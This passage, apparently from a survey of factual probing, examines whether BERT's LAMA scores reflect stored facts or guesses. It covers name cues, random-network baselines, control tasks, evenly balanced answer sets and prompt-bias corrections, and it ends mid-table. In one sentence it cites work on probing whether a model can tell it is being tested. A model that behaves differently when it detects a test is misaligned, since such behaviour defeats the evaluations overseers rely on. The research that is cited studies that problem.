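The most likely cause of BERT's drop is the names themselves, not that the deleted questions were about better-known people and products. Poerner and colleagues tested a version of their own system that replaced each subject's name with a vector trained on Wikipedia's text and links, which gave BERT information about the subject but not the spelling of its name. That version scored 29.1% on the full test and 28.2% after both filters, so without the names, the deleted questions were hardly easier than the rest.

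### What LAMA-UHN does to the prompts' scores

Zhong and colleagues scored all the prompting methods on the T-REx part of LAMA-UHN, which keeps about 80% of the original facts.

| Method (BERT-base) | LAMA | LAMA-UHN |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 22.0% | 23.8% |
| Manual | 31.1% | 21.8% |
| LPAQA | 34.1% | 28.7% |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 31.3% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 38.4% |

On the filtered test, BERT with the manual prompts does worse than a rule that gives one fixed answer per relation. This doesn't show that BERT holds only name associations, because the fixed answers were chosen from the test itself and several manual templates hardly work. On *genre*, the manual prompt scores 0.2% after filtering, while always answering "jazz" would score roughly 55%. That relation alone accounts for more than one point of the two-point deficit in the overall average. On *capital*, where a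 fixed answer is nearly useless, BERT still gets 51.5% of the filtered questions right. The average does show that a score of 31.1% is weaker evidence of stored facts than it first seemed.

OptiPrompt's lead over the manual prompts fell only from 17.5 points to 16.6. Jiang and colleagues' ensembles also kept a large lead on LAMA-UHN, which they took as a sign that their methods retrieve knowledge that can't be inferred from names. These leads are weaker evidence of that than they seem, because the filters remove only some of the cues that a trained probe could use.

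The person-name filter deletes questions whose answers BERT can guess from a person's name, using associations it learned in pretraining. Neither filter checks for other cues that a probe can learn from its training facts. Both filters keep all 225 *member of* questions, so the link between "football" and FIFA is as useful to a probe as before. Majority answers also remain, and the fixed-answer score rises slightly.

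A few of Zhong and colleagues' examples show the two kinds of cue separately. For the English trade unionist Tom Mann, BERT with the manual prompt correctly gave his language as English, while Naive Bayes answered French. If BERT was guessing from the name, it had learned that cue in pretraining. For Dude Harlino, an actor, BERT with the manual prompt answered "lawyer", but Naive Bayes and OptiPrompt both answered "actor". Zhong and colleagues think OptiPrompt had learned a link between part of the name and the profession, which would be a cue from the training facts. For Jan van Krimpen, whose native language was Dutch, every method was right, and either kind of cue would have been enough.

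### Predictable facts can also be known facts

Subtracting the Naive Bayes score from a probe's score, which leaves 24.0 points for OptiPrompt, does not measure recall, because BERT may have already stored some of the facts that the training data can predict. BERT-base scored 85.5% on *manufacturer* with a manual prompt and no training facts, so it must have correctly answered many of the questions that Naive Bayes could also answer. Some of those answers may have come from copying the brand out of the name, but BERT's pretraining text very likely also included the fact that BMW makes BMWs.

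LAMA-UHN has the same weakness, because it removes questions BERT could have guessed, such as the one about Jean Marais, even if BERT had also stored the fact. Zhong and colleagues later used the Naive Bayes predictions to help sort LAMA into easy and hard facts, but "easy" means only that the training data could have supplied the answer. The predictors use no prompt or language model, so they also can't show whether a given prompt learned the patterns they found.

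## Prompts trained on networks that hold no facts

A word-counting classifier can predict almost a quarter of LAMA from the training facts, but this doesn't show that a prompt can learn the same patterns. Training the prompt on a network with random weights can test this. Such a network has never processed any text and has no facts to recall, so correct answers beyond chance must come from the training facts.

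### The same problem in linguistic probes

Researchers first used this kind of check on linguistic probes. These are small classifiers that take the vector a language model computes for a word and predict a grammatical property, such as whether the word is a noun or a verb. If a probe does well, the vectors may already encode that property, or the probe may have learned to predict it from its own training examples.

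In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) separated recall from new learning by giving the probe a second task, which they called a control task. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 grammatical tags, and that tag was the correct answer wherever the word occurred. Knowing English doesn't help with this task, so a probe can only memorise which tag goes with which word. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

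"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on ELMo, one of the models that Petroni and colleagues compared on LAMA. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random tags. A probe with one extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. Because the second probe could memorise most of the random tags, its 97.3% is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech.

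Hewitt and Liang also ran ELMo's word vectors through untrained layers, to see how much the trained layers added. The linear probe was almost as accurate on the untrained layers (96.3%) as on ELMo's second trained layer (96.6%), but its selectivity was much lower, at 20.6 points compared with 31.4. Probes on the untrained layers seem to have relied more on recognising individual words. A random network can therefore match a trained one in probe accuracy for reasons that have little to do with what the trained one contains.

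Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed changing the vectors instead of the labels. A *control function* c takes the vector R that a model computes for a word and discards some of its information, for example everything except which word it is. They measured what the model adds beyond this as the gain:

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

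Here T is the grammatical tag, R is the vector, and I(T; R) is their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the tag. In English, the uncertainty was 3.61 bits without a vector, 0.39 bits given a standard vector for the word alone, and 0.23 bits given the vector from a multilingual version of BERT. BERT's gain over the standard vector was therefore 0.16 bits.

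The true gain can't be negative, because discarding information never helps. Yet the estimate was above zero in only five of the eleven languages tested, and in Turkish it was −0.13 bits. The paper attributes this to limited training data, since a probe may need more examples to make use of a richer vector. The same problem can distort any comparison between a full network and a reduced one.

Pimentel and colleagues also rejected Hewitt and Liang's question of whether the model encodes the information or the probe learned the task. They called this a false dichotomy, because a probe can only learn a task from vectors that contain the necessary information. They recommended using the most accurate probe available.

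This argument doesn't apply well to facts. A subject's name normally determines the object, and even a network with random weights gives different names different vectors. A perfect probe with a list of every fact in the world could look up Florence from the random vector for Dante. By this standard, the random network would contain every birthplace on the list. Researchers probing for facts have to find out where the list came from, and measuring the amount of information in the vector can't show that. Pimentel and colleagues also allowed for comparing models by how easily a probe can extract the information, but they knew of almost no attempt to define this rigorously.

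### Three ways of removing what BERT learned

Zhong and colleagues adapted these ideas to factual prompts with three controls. Each uses BERT's design and the same training facts as the ordinary probes.

1. The *random-model baseline* gives every weight in BERT a random value and then trains a prompt on the result. This removes everything that pretraining supplied, including facts, word meanings and grammar. The weights stay fixed, so only the prompt can learn.
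2. The *random-embeddings baseline* makes only the word vectors random and keeps BERT's inner layers. The network can no longer tell that the token "Dante" has anything to do with poetry or Italy. BERT uses the same word vectors to read its input and to score possible answers, so this control scrambles both ends.
3. The *fine-tuned random network* also starts from random values but involves no prompt search. Training adjusts all of the network's 110 million weights. Zhong and colleagues added it to get a better estimate of how many LAMA facts the training data can predict.

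"Factual Probing Is [MASK]" compares its random-model baseline to a control function and its random-embeddings baseline to a control task. The second comparison is loose because the baseline keeps the real answers, whereas a control task assigns random ones. If the training data links "Football" to FIFA, a probe can still learn that link when random vectors represent the words.

A trained prompt can get an answer even out of a random network. For each blank, the network computes a vector and outputs the token whose own vector fits it best. Changing the prompt changes the vector at the blank, even if the weights in between are meaningless. Gradient descent can therefore adjust the prompt until the blank's vector fits the random vector for "jazz", and the network will then output "jazz" for nearly every subject.

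### What the random networks answered

Zhong and colleagues report the results for each relation and how many of the correct answers were the majority answer in the training data. Their figures for BERT-base, averaged over the 41 relations, are below.

| Network | Method | Correct | Correct with the majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights random | AutoPrompt | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All weights random | OptiPrompt | 16.6% | 15.9% |
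| All weights random | Fine-tuning | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| Word vectors random | AutoPrompt | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Word vectors random | OptiPrompt | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Word vectors random | Fine-tuning | 25.8% | 15.5% |

On the fully random network, OptiPrompt learned little more than each relation's most common answer. It got 72.3% of *continent* right by answering Antarctica, and 53.7% of *religion* right by giving that relation's most common answer. It scored zero on both capital relations, where no answer is common.

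The clearest exception was *languages spoken*. OptiPrompt got 25.3% of these facts right on the random network, but only 7.3% with the majority answer. It called some people English speakers and others French speakers. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had learned which names go with which language or was giving the two answers roughly at random, in proportion to their frequency in the training data.

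Fine-tuning the random network picked up links between names and answers in the training facts that a prompt on the same network couldn't learn. On *manufacturer*, OptiPrompt scored 8.9% on the random network, all from the majority answer, while fine-tuning scored 70.2% and the word-counting classifier 62.0%. On *member of*, OptiPrompt scored 2.2% and fine-tuning 56.4%.

The prompt learned more when BERT kept its pretrained inner layers and only the word vectors were random. OptiPrompt's score on *member of* rose from 2.2% to 45.8%. Some of the other gains probably came from an ability the inner layers had retained. Fine-tuning scored 1.6% on *named after* when all weights were random and 50.8% when only the word vectors were. On *applies to jurisdiction*, its score rose from 9.7% to 54.9%. In both relations, the subject's name often contains the answer, as "Governor of Tasmania" contains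 "Tasmania". The inner layers may have learned in pretraining to copy a token from the sentence into the blank. Copying would still work with random word vectors, because the same vector represents a token in the sentence and in the list of possible answers. If so, some of this baseline's correct answers did not come from the training facts.

### Why AutoPrompt's zero does not clear it

AutoPrompt can learn answers from training data, even though it scored 0.0% on the fully random network. Zhong and colleagues found six relations for which its prompt made the ordinary pretrained BERT give the majority answer more than 95% of the time. One was *genre*, for which the prompt produces "jazz".

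| Relation | AutoPrompt's prompt | Usual answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position played on a team | X played colors skier ↔ defensive ___ | midfielder | 41.7% |
| Position held | X explorers voting municipal → consecrated ___ | bishop | 27.2% |
| Instrument | X playingdrum concertoative electric ___ | piano | 23.1% |
| Occupation | X supporters studied politicians musician turned ___ | politician | 13.6% |
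| Employer | X 1987adeNBC computing succeeded ___ | IBM | 7.8% |

The *position held* prompt made BERT answer "bishop" for every subject in the test, which accounts for the prompt's whole score. Together, the six relations contribute about 3.5 of the 11.1 points that AutoPrompt gained over the manual prompts on LAMA.

Some of these prompts partly make sense. In English, "consecrated" often appears near "bishop", and "computing" near "IBM". AutoPrompt can only choose among existing tokens, so to produce a particular answer it needs tokens that BERT already associates with that answer. A random network has no such associations. AutoPrompt's result of zero therefore shows that its search fails on a random network, but it is weak evidence of what the search learns from training data when run on BERT.

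For *occupation*, LPAQA's highest-ranked phrases, such as "___ and actors X" and "___ and player X", also reflect some of the most common answers in Wikidata.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* (2023) tests how well prompts learned by methods like AutoPrompt withstand random and adversarial changes, and compares them with manual prompts and fine-tuning. It does so because these methods learn from few examples and produce prompts that look nothing like those people write. This kind of test needs no random network. It can show that a prompt is fragile, but the model may still be recalling facts when given a fragile prompt.

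### Random networks are harder to train

Zhong and colleagues expected the random-model baseline to understate what a prompt can learn, because a prompt is harder to train on a random network. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) provide some of the best evidence for this in *Probing via Prompting*, although they studied grammar, not facts. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2, a next-word predictor about the size of BERT-base, and for a copy of it with random weights.

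On real grammatical tags, the prompts scored 94.3% with the pretrained network and 13.1% with the random one. Always guessing the most common tag would score 12.6%. Li and colleagues took the random network's low score as a sign that a soft prompt learns very little by itself. They then ran a control task like Hewitt and Liang's, which gives each word a random tag. The prompts scored 74.5% with the pretrained network and 7.7% with the random one, just above the 6.6% from always guessing the most common tag.

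GPT-2 could not have learned these tags in pretraining, since Li and colleagues made them up. Nearly all of the 74.5% must therefore have come from the prompt's training data. Subtracting the random network's score would wrongly attribute about 67 points to GPT-2's prior knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest that a trained prompt can steer a pretrained network's computations towards many different tasks, while the noise in a random network interferes with this.

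Factual prompts probably learn much less than this. Li and colleagues had about 116,000 training examples, while AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt had at most 1,000 facts per relation. Memorising words also helps in their control task because the words come up again in the test, whereas a held-out fact usually has a new subject. The size of the error won't be the same for factual prompts, but its direction probably will be, because a prompt can learn things from its training data on a pretrained network that it can't learn on a random one. The random-model baseline would be misleading in the same way in experiments that relabel whole factual relations, which are described later.

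Control tasks avoid this problem because they keep the pretrained weights and change the labels. Researchers have since used them on larger models, for questions other than facts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) includes control tasks in its probing of LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its linear probes predict whether an internal state taken from a written-out chain of reasoning will produce the right answer when inserted into a run without the reasoning.

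A baseline can matter even when nobody trains the probe. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines a method for detecting whether a model can tell that it is being tested. The method takes the difference between the model's average internal states on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that don't. Noël built a direction that carried no information about testing, and it still reproduced a substantial fraction of the published scores because the two sets of test items also differed in their surface form. A manual factual prompt has a similar weakness when BERT guesses a person's language from their name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, has a section on control tasks and selectivity.

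### Four models compared

Zhong and colleagues also used the random-model baseline to compare BERT-base with BERT-large, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a BERT variant that reuses the same weights in several layers. They kept only the LAMA test facts whose answer is a single token in every model's vocabulary, and collected new training facts from T-REx, up to 1,000 per relation. The second number in each cell is the score on a random network of the same design.

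| Model | Manual | LPAQA | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 30.6% | 35.6% | 44.6% / 0.0% | 50.8% / 19.9% | 51.9% / 19.8% |
| BERT-large | 32.2% | 36.2% | 44.5% / 0.1% | 52.7% / 19.3% | 54.9% / 19.6% |
| RoBERTa | 23.6% | 29.3% | 38.6% / 0.0% | 47.8% / 19.6% | 52.3% / 21.4% |
| ALBERT | 27.4% | 29.8% | 33.2% / 0.0% | 44.6% / 16.9% | 52.8% / 21.1% |

OptiPrompt scored 19.9% on a random BERT-base, higher than the 16.6% on the full test. The new training facts may explain some of the difference. They all came from T-REx, like the test facts, while some of the earlier training facts came from elsewhere in Wikidata, so the most common answers in the new set may have matched the test better.

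BERT-large beat BERT-base by 1.9 points with OptiPrompt. This could be because a larger network is better at finding patterns in the training facts, but BERT-large did slightly worse than BERT-base when both had random weights. Zhong and colleagues took this as evidence that BERT-large stores 1 or 2% more of the facts. BERT-large also led by 1.6 points with manual prompts, which use no training facts, and this supports their view. The comparison with random weights is weaker evidence because it doesn't measure how well each network can learn from training facts after pretraining.

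With manual prompts, RoBERTa scored 8.6 points below BERT-large, but the gap shrank to 4.9 points with OptiPrompt and 2.6 after fine-tuning. One explanation is that RoBERTa held many facts that the prompts failed to elicit. Zhong and colleagues suggested that RoBERTa may also have caught up partly by learning more from the training facts, since fine-tuning on random networks did better with RoBERTa's design than with BERT-large's.

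The same pattern is stronger in ALBERT. Switching from OptiPrompt to fine-tuning raised its score by 8.2 points with pretrained weights and by 4.2 points with random ones. The corresponding changes were +4.5 and +1.8 points for RoBERTa, +2.2 and +0.3 for BERT-large, and +1.1 and −0.1 for BERT-base. The models that gained most with pretrained weights also gained most with random ones. This fits Zhong and colleagues' explanation, but the comparison covers only four models, and differences of a point or two between random networks could be chance. They also wondered whether RoBERTa and ALBERT store fewer facts because their pretraining text covered more genres, but these scores can't test that.

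### Easy and hard facts

Averages don't show whether a probe improved on the same facts that could be predicted from the training data. Zhong and colleagues therefore labelled a LAMA fact *easy* if at least one of three predictors got it right: the word-counting classifier, the fine-tuned random network, or BERT fine-tuned with random word vectors. This gave 10,546 easy facts, and they labelled the remaining 23,493 *hard*.

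| BERT-base | Manual | LPAQA | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy facts | 41.5% | 47.0% | 68.2% | 75.6% |
| Hard facts | 24.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt gained 26.7 points over the manual prompts on easy facts but only 2.4 on hard ones. OptiPrompt gained 34.1 points on easy facts and 8.7 on hard ones. About 31% of the facts are easy, so OptiPrompt's gain on them adds roughly 0.31 × 34.1 = 10.6 points to its overall score. Its gain on the hard facts adds roughly 0.69 × 8.7 = 6.0 points.

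These add up to 16.6 points, but OptiPrompt gained 17.5. The calculation weights each part by its number of facts, while the scores in the table are averages over relations. For example, *capital of* has only one easy fact, which the model answered correctly with the manual prompt but not with OptiPrompt. That error lowers OptiPrompt's average on easy facts by 2.4 points, as much as missing every easy fact in a relation with hundreds of them would.

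Zhong and colleagues also list the scores on easy and hard facts for each relation. Dividing the gain within each relation and then averaging gives a better estimate.

| Method | Total gain over manual | From easy facts | From hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPAQA | 3.0 points | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 11.1 points | 9.5 | 1.6 |
| OptiPrompt | 17.5 points | 12.4 | 5.1 |

By either calculation, most of the gain came from facts that were predictable from the training data, including about 85% of AutoPrompt's gain. Half of AutoPrompt's remaining gain came from *country of citizenship*, where the manual template scored zero. Excluding the predictable facts, AutoPrompt hardly improved on the manual prompts across the other 40 relations combined.

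OptiPrompt's 5.1 points on hard facts are better evidence that a trained prompt can elicit facts. Two of its correct answers look much like recall. Francis Hagerup, a Norwegian politician, worked in Oslo, and the Canadian prime minister William Lyon Mackenzie King worked in Ottawa. LPAQA's prompt produced "London", the majority answer, for both, while AutoPrompt's produced "Copenhagen" for Hagerup and "Montreal" for King. Only OptiPrompt's prompt produced the right cities. The manual prompt had produced "Canada" for King, so the training data may have supplied the cue that the answer should be a city, and BERT's pretrained weights may have supplied which city.

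### What the split leaves uncertain

BERT may already have stored some of the easy facts. With the manual prompts, which were not fitted to the training facts, it got 41.5% of the easy facts right and only 24.3% of the hard ones. Facts that fit a common pattern therefore seem to be easier for pretrained BERT as well. On the easy facts about citizenship, LPAQA's "X is a citizen of ___" scored 74.7%, while the faulty manual template scored zero. Much of that improvement probably came from eliciting facts BERT had stored, even though the split classifies them as facts that training could have taught.

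Some of the hard facts can also be predicted from the training data. The clearest evidence is in the *capital* relation, where OptiPrompt got 11.8% of the 702 facts, or about 83, right on the network with random word vectors. Yet the split counts only two facts in this relation as easy, because its three predictors don't include OptiPrompt. OptiPrompt therefore got at least 80 of the "hard" capitals right when BERT no longer had any usable word vectors. Many of them may be like Sarajevo Canton, whose capital, Sarajevo, can be copied from the name. Zhong and colleagues acknowledged that other methods might be able to predict some of the hard facts.

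The hard facts also put prompts with a strong bias at a disadvantage. On *continent*, the 705 easy facts make up 72.3% of the relation, exactly the share whose answer is Antarctica, so the hard set contains only other continents. On *position played*, the share of easy facts likewise matches the share of midfielders. AutoPrompt's prompt got all of these easy facts right and none of the hard ones. A prompt that always produces "midfielder" hides whatever BERT had stored about other players, such as goalkeepers, so the score of zero on the hard facts doesn't show that BERT knew nothing about them.

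This bias probably explains some of the relations where training made the results worse. On hard facts, OptiPrompt scored below the manual prompts for nine relations and AutoPrompt for 17. For *instrument*, the manual prompt got 7.5% of the hard facts right and OptiPrompt 1.4%. When BERT was asked who made the SNES-CD, a games console planned by Sony, it answered "IBM", the most common manufacturer, with both optimized prompts, but gave the right answer with LPAQA's prompt. So a low score on hard facts can mean either that BERT lacks the facts or that the prompt's bias suppresses them.

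### Why subtraction does not count known facts

Subtracting the random network's score may not isolate recall. For OptiPrompt on BERT-base, the subtraction gives 50.8 − 19.9 = 30.9%, almost exactly the 30.6% that the manual prompts scored on the same test. Treating this remainder as recall would suggest that training the prompt elicited nothing new.

Subtracting the random network's score has the same flaw as subtracting the word-counting classifier's score. On *native language*, OptiPrompt scored 86.8% on pretrained BERT and 60.1% on the random network, where it answered "French" for everyone. Subtracting leaves 26.7%, which treats every French speaker as someone whose language BERT could not have learned in pretraining. But the manual prompt scored 72.2% using only what BERT had learned in pretraining.

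Li and colleagues' random tags show the opposite error, where subtracting the random network's score still credits the model with knowledge that the prompt learned from its training data. The scores don't show which error is larger for a given relation. A random network's score does show that a method can learn at least that many answers from its training facts. OptiPrompt learned about a sixth of LAMA's answers this way, but AutoPrompt's prompts for "bishop" and "midfielder" show that a score of zero doesn't rule out such learning.

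## Changing the test's answers to expose guessing

Cao and colleagues kept the pretrained model but changed the test. They used LAMA's 41 relations and existing prompts with a new set of facts, WIKI-UNI, in which every answer to a relation occurs equally often. If a probe recalls facts, its predictions should become as evenly spread as the answers. If it mostly repeats the same few answers, its predictions should hardly change, and its accuracy should fall.

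### How WIKI-UNI evens out the answers

For each relation, Cao and colleagues drew 50,000 random triples with single-token objects from Wikidata and removed any whose object was missing from the model's vocabulary. They then found the median number of triples per object, deleted every object with fewer, and randomly removed triples from the rest until each object had the median number.

Suppose a sample of birthplaces has 400 people born in London, 150 in Paris, 20 in Florence, 8 in Bergen and 3 in Cork. The median city has 20 people, so Bergen and Cork drop out and the other three cities keep 20 people each. Always answering "London" would get 69% of the original sample right but only 33% of the new one.

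WIKI-UNI has about 70,000 facts, roughly twice as many as LAMA's T-REx part.

### What BERT answered

These are the results for BERT-large with the manual prompts, averaged over relations.

| | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Facts covered by the commonest answer | 22.04% | 1.68% |
| Facts covered by the five commonest answers | 48.03% | 7.78% |
| Facts covered by the five commonest predictions | 57.93% | 52.18% |
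| Accuracy | 30.36% | 16.47% |

Although the answers changed completely, BERT's predictions stayed almost as concentrated as before, and on much the same words. Cao and colleagues compared how often BERT predicted each answer on the two tests and found a correlation above 0.8 for more than half of the relations. RoBERTa-large behaved similarly. Its accuracy fell from 23.65% to 13.59%, and its five most common predictions still covered 63.58% of WIKI-UNI.

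The table implies that at least 44% of BERT's predictions on WIKI-UNI were wrong guesses drawn from its five favourite answers. BERT gave those answers 52.18% of the time, but no five answers are correct for more than 7.78% of the facts on average.

By the same limit, at least 8.7 of BERT's 16.47 points came from answers outside the top five, so BERT did more than repeat its favourite answers. Some of these may still be guesses from names, since WIKI-UNI, unlike LAMA-UHN, doesn't filter out facts where the name hints at the answer.

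A model that recalls every fact it holds and guesses a common answer for the rest would also produce concentrated predictions. So the result is strong evidence that BERT's wrong answers are guesses, but weaker evidence that its correct answers on LAMA were guesses too.

### Rarer answers and harder facts

Accuracy may also have fallen because WIKI-UNI tests facts that BERT is less likely to have stored. If London is the answer no more often than Florence, the average answer is rarer, and Petroni and colleagues had found that BERT-large did better when the answer was common in its training text. The two tests also have different sources. T-REx pairs Wikidata triples with Wikipedia text, which BERT trained on, while a random Wikidata triple may not appear in any Wikipedia sentence.

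Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, measured how much this kind of coverage matters. They trained several models further on 99,000 sentences, taken either from the Wikipedia passages that accompany LAMA's facts or from general web text. On 32 of LAMA's relations, BERT-large started at 39.1% and rose to 42.5% with the Wikipedia sentences, but fell to 33.1% with the web text. GPT-2 medium, whose original training text did not include Wikipedia, scored 33.1% with the Wikipedia sentences and 22.1% with the web text.

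The 2021 study does not control for difficulty, since it doesn't match the two tests on how well known the subjects are, how common the answers are, or whether BERT's training text stated the facts. The drop from 30.36% to 16.47% therefore reflects both fewer lucky guesses and possibly harder questions, in unknown proportions.

The *BEAR* benchmark (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) evens out how often each answer is correct. It gives preference to well-known subjects and objects, because random sampling from Wikidata favours obscure entries, such as small islands near Antarctica. It also leaves out subjects whose names reveal the answer. For each fact, the model ranks complete sentences, one for each possible answer.

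BERT-large scored only 19.9% on this test, where random choice would score 4.7%, so obscure facts are unlikely to be the whole reason for its low score on WIKI-UNI. Llama 2 13B, a next-word model with 13 billion weights that Meta released in 2023, scored 66.9%, so evening out the answers doesn't necessarily lead to low scores.

### Hiding the subject

To find out why BERT favoured certain answers, Cao and colleagues replaced the subject of the question with BERT's mask symbol, which turns "Steve Jobs was born in ___" into "___ was born in ___". They then recorded the probability BERT gave to each word in the last blank. Without a subject, these probabilities, called the prompt-only distribution, reflect only the prompt and what BERT learned in pretraining about similar sentences.

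For more than half of the relations, the prompt-only distribution had a correlation above 0.6 with BERT's predictions for the real subjects in WIKI-UNI. This held for manual, mined and automatic prompts. Cao and colleagues described BERT's method as "guided guessing", in which the prompt supplies a set of likely answers and the subject only moderately affects the choice. They found that in the relations with low correlations, the subject mainly indicated the type of answer to give.

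Preferring common answers is reasonable when the subject is hidden, just as a large city is a sensible guess for an unnamed person's birthplace. The preference becomes a problem when it overrides what the model has learned about a named person, and a correlation over a whole relation can't show how often that happens.

### Do better prompts merely fit the test?

Cao and colleagues then asked why some prompts score higher than others on LAMA. They compared each prompt-only distribution with the test's answers, using KL divergence, a measure of how poorly one probability distribution matches another. For a distribution of answers P and a prompt-only distribution Q, the usual formula is

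D(P‖Q) = Σ P(o) log (P(o) / Q(o))

where the sum runs over the possible answers o. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical, and it grows when Q gives little probability to answers that are common in P. Suppose half the answers in a test are Paris and half are London. A prompt-only distribution of 90% Paris and 10% London would have a divergence of 0.74 bits. Cao and colleagues don't print their formula, so the unit and direction of their figures are uncertain, but a lower figure means a closer match in any case.

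| Prompts (BERT-large) | Accuracy on LAMA | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 30.36% | 12.27 |
| Mined (LPAQA) | 39.49% | 10.40 |
| Automatic (AutoPrompt) | 40.36% | 10.27 |

They concluded that "better" prompts fit LAMA's answers more closely and do not retrieve facts better. Their examples for single relations look even stronger.

| Relation | Manual prompt | Accuracy | KL | Mined prompt | Accuracy | KL |
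|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work location | X used to work in ___ | 11.01% | 19.07 | X was born in ___ | 40.25% | 2.21 |
| Citizenship | X is ___ citizen | 0.00% | 24.67 | X returned to ___ | 43.58% | 6.32 |
| Instance of | X is a ___ | 30.15% | 22.98 | X is a small ___ | 52.60% | 13.98 |

*Work location* gives the strongest support for their conclusion. The prompt "X was born in ___" is about birthplace, yet it scores almost four times as high as the "used to work in" prompt. It can't score higher because it expresses the relation more clearly. But BERT reliably completes it with a city, whereas "used to work in" could also lead to an industry or a country. BERT may also associate a person with a city without distinguishing whether they were born or worked there. The answer would then depend on something stored about the person, but it would not be good evidence that BERT had stored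 where they worked.

The averages for the three prompt sets are much weaker evidence. The mined and automatic prompts nearly tie on both measures, so the only useful comparison in the table is between the manual prompts and the other two sets. The correlation also doesn't show that the closer fit caused the higher accuracy.

One reason is that KL divergence falls when a prompt elicits the right type of answer. The manual *citizenship* prompt leads BERT to answer with adjectives, so BERT presumably gives country names very little probability when the subject is hidden. Any prompt that leads BERT to name countries would have a much lower divergence, even if it favoured no particular country. Such a prompt could also elicit citizenships BERT had stored.

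Fitting the answers can explain part of the gain from better prompts, but not their whole score. A probe that ignores the subject can get at most 22.04% on LAMA as a whole and about 10% on *citizenship*, where the prompt "X returned to ___" scored 43.58%. Most of that prompt's correct answers must have depended on the subject, through either stored facts or clues in the name.

Prompt wording also affects scores when it hasn't been fitted to training facts. Cao and colleagues (2022) tested at least five equivalent prompts for each relation. BERT-large averaged 23.5% with the worst prompt for each relation and 46.7% with the best. On *languages spoken*, its score ranged from 3.9% to 65.4%. Changing the subject's name could also change the answer. BERT-large completed "The capital of the U.S. is ___" with "Washington", but answered "Chicago" when "America" replaced "the U.S."

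The 2022 paper explains these effects with a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what. A tester wants to know how the model affects the score, but people's usual writing habits influence the model's training text, the prompt and the names in the test. A model can therefore score well because the prompt resembles its training text. The paper treats the overlap between training text and test facts as another source of bias.

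The paper's remedy is to average each model's score over several prompts and several names for each subject. The researchers ranked eight models on 1,000 random selections of 20 relations. The most common ranking came up 5.5% of the time with randomly chosen prompts and names, and 68.5% of the time after averaging. Averaging makes comparisons between models more stable, but it doesn't show whether a particular answer was recalled. The researchers left trained prompts out of their analysis.

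### Trained prompts on the evened-out test

Scoring better prompts on WIKI-UNI tests more directly whether they merely fit LAMA. The 2021 paper does not report WIKI-UNI accuracy for mined or automatic prompts, but two later studies do.

In *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024) compared the prompts on BERT-base and allowed only answers of the right type, such as cities for birthplaces. OptiPrompt led the manual prompts by 12.6 points on LAMA but by only 3.1 on WIKI-UNI. AutoPrompt's lead fell from 6.8 points to 0.6, and LPAQA's prompts scored slightly below the manual ones. These results mostly support Cao and colleagues.

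Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction*, found that P-tuning still had a larger lead over manual prompts on WIKI-UNI. BERT-base scored 22.3% with P-tuning and 14.8% with manual prompts, a lead of 7.5 points. On LAMA, the lead was 19.8 points.

The difference between the two studies may come largely from type cues. Wang and colleagues do not mention restricting the answers by type, and their LAMA score with manual prompts, 29.6%, is close to the usual 31.1%. Xu and colleagues' restriction raised the score with manual prompts to 37.1% but left OptiPrompt's score about where Zhong and colleagues had measured it. If the test already supplies the type, a trained prompt has less to add. The studies used different soft prompts, though, so the comparison is rough.

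The remaining lead does not cleanly measure elicitation either. A trained prompt's bias toward common answers can still hide stored facts, and evening out the answers does not remove the links between names and answers.

Wang and colleagues also evened out the training data by cutting each relation's two most common answers to as many examples as the third had. P-tuning's prompt-only distributions became more even, which suggests that uneven training data had caused some of the preference. Its LAMA score fell only from 49.4% to 48.8%. Prefix-tuning, which adds trained vectors in front of the manual prompt, lost more than five points. Discarding training facts could itself lower scores, so this loss doesn't measure how much the uneven answers had contributed.

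### Subtracting a prompt's preference

Xu and colleagues developed a correction that needs no training facts. It works as follows:

1. Run BERT on the normal prompt and record the last vector it computes for the blank, before it scores any words.
2. Run it again with the subject hidden and record the same vector.
3. Subtract the second vector from the first and use the result to score the possible answers.

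BERT scores a word by multiplying its vector by the vector at the blank and adding up the products, so subtracting the vectors is roughly the same as subtracting the scores. The correction therefore ranks answers approximately by

log P(o | t(s)) − log P(o | t(mask))

where t(mask) is the prompt with the subject hidden. An answer ranks highly if naming the subject makes it much more probable than it was before.

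For *religion*, BERT-base gave "Christian" a probability of about 90% with the subject hidden, and it also answered "Christian" for Albanians, where the expected answer is "Muslim". Suppose, with invented numbers, that naming Albanians lowers "Christian" from 90% to 60% and raises "Muslim" from 5% to 30%. "Christian" is still the most probable answer, but "Muslim" is six times as probable as before, so it ranks first after the correction. BERT's answer did change to "Muslim" when Xu and colleagues applied the method.

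The first column of figures below shows what each prompt would score on LAMA if BERT always gave the prompt's favourite answer.

| Prompts (BERT-base) | Favourite answer only, LAMA | LAMA | LAMA, corrected | WIKI-UNI | WIKI-UNI, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
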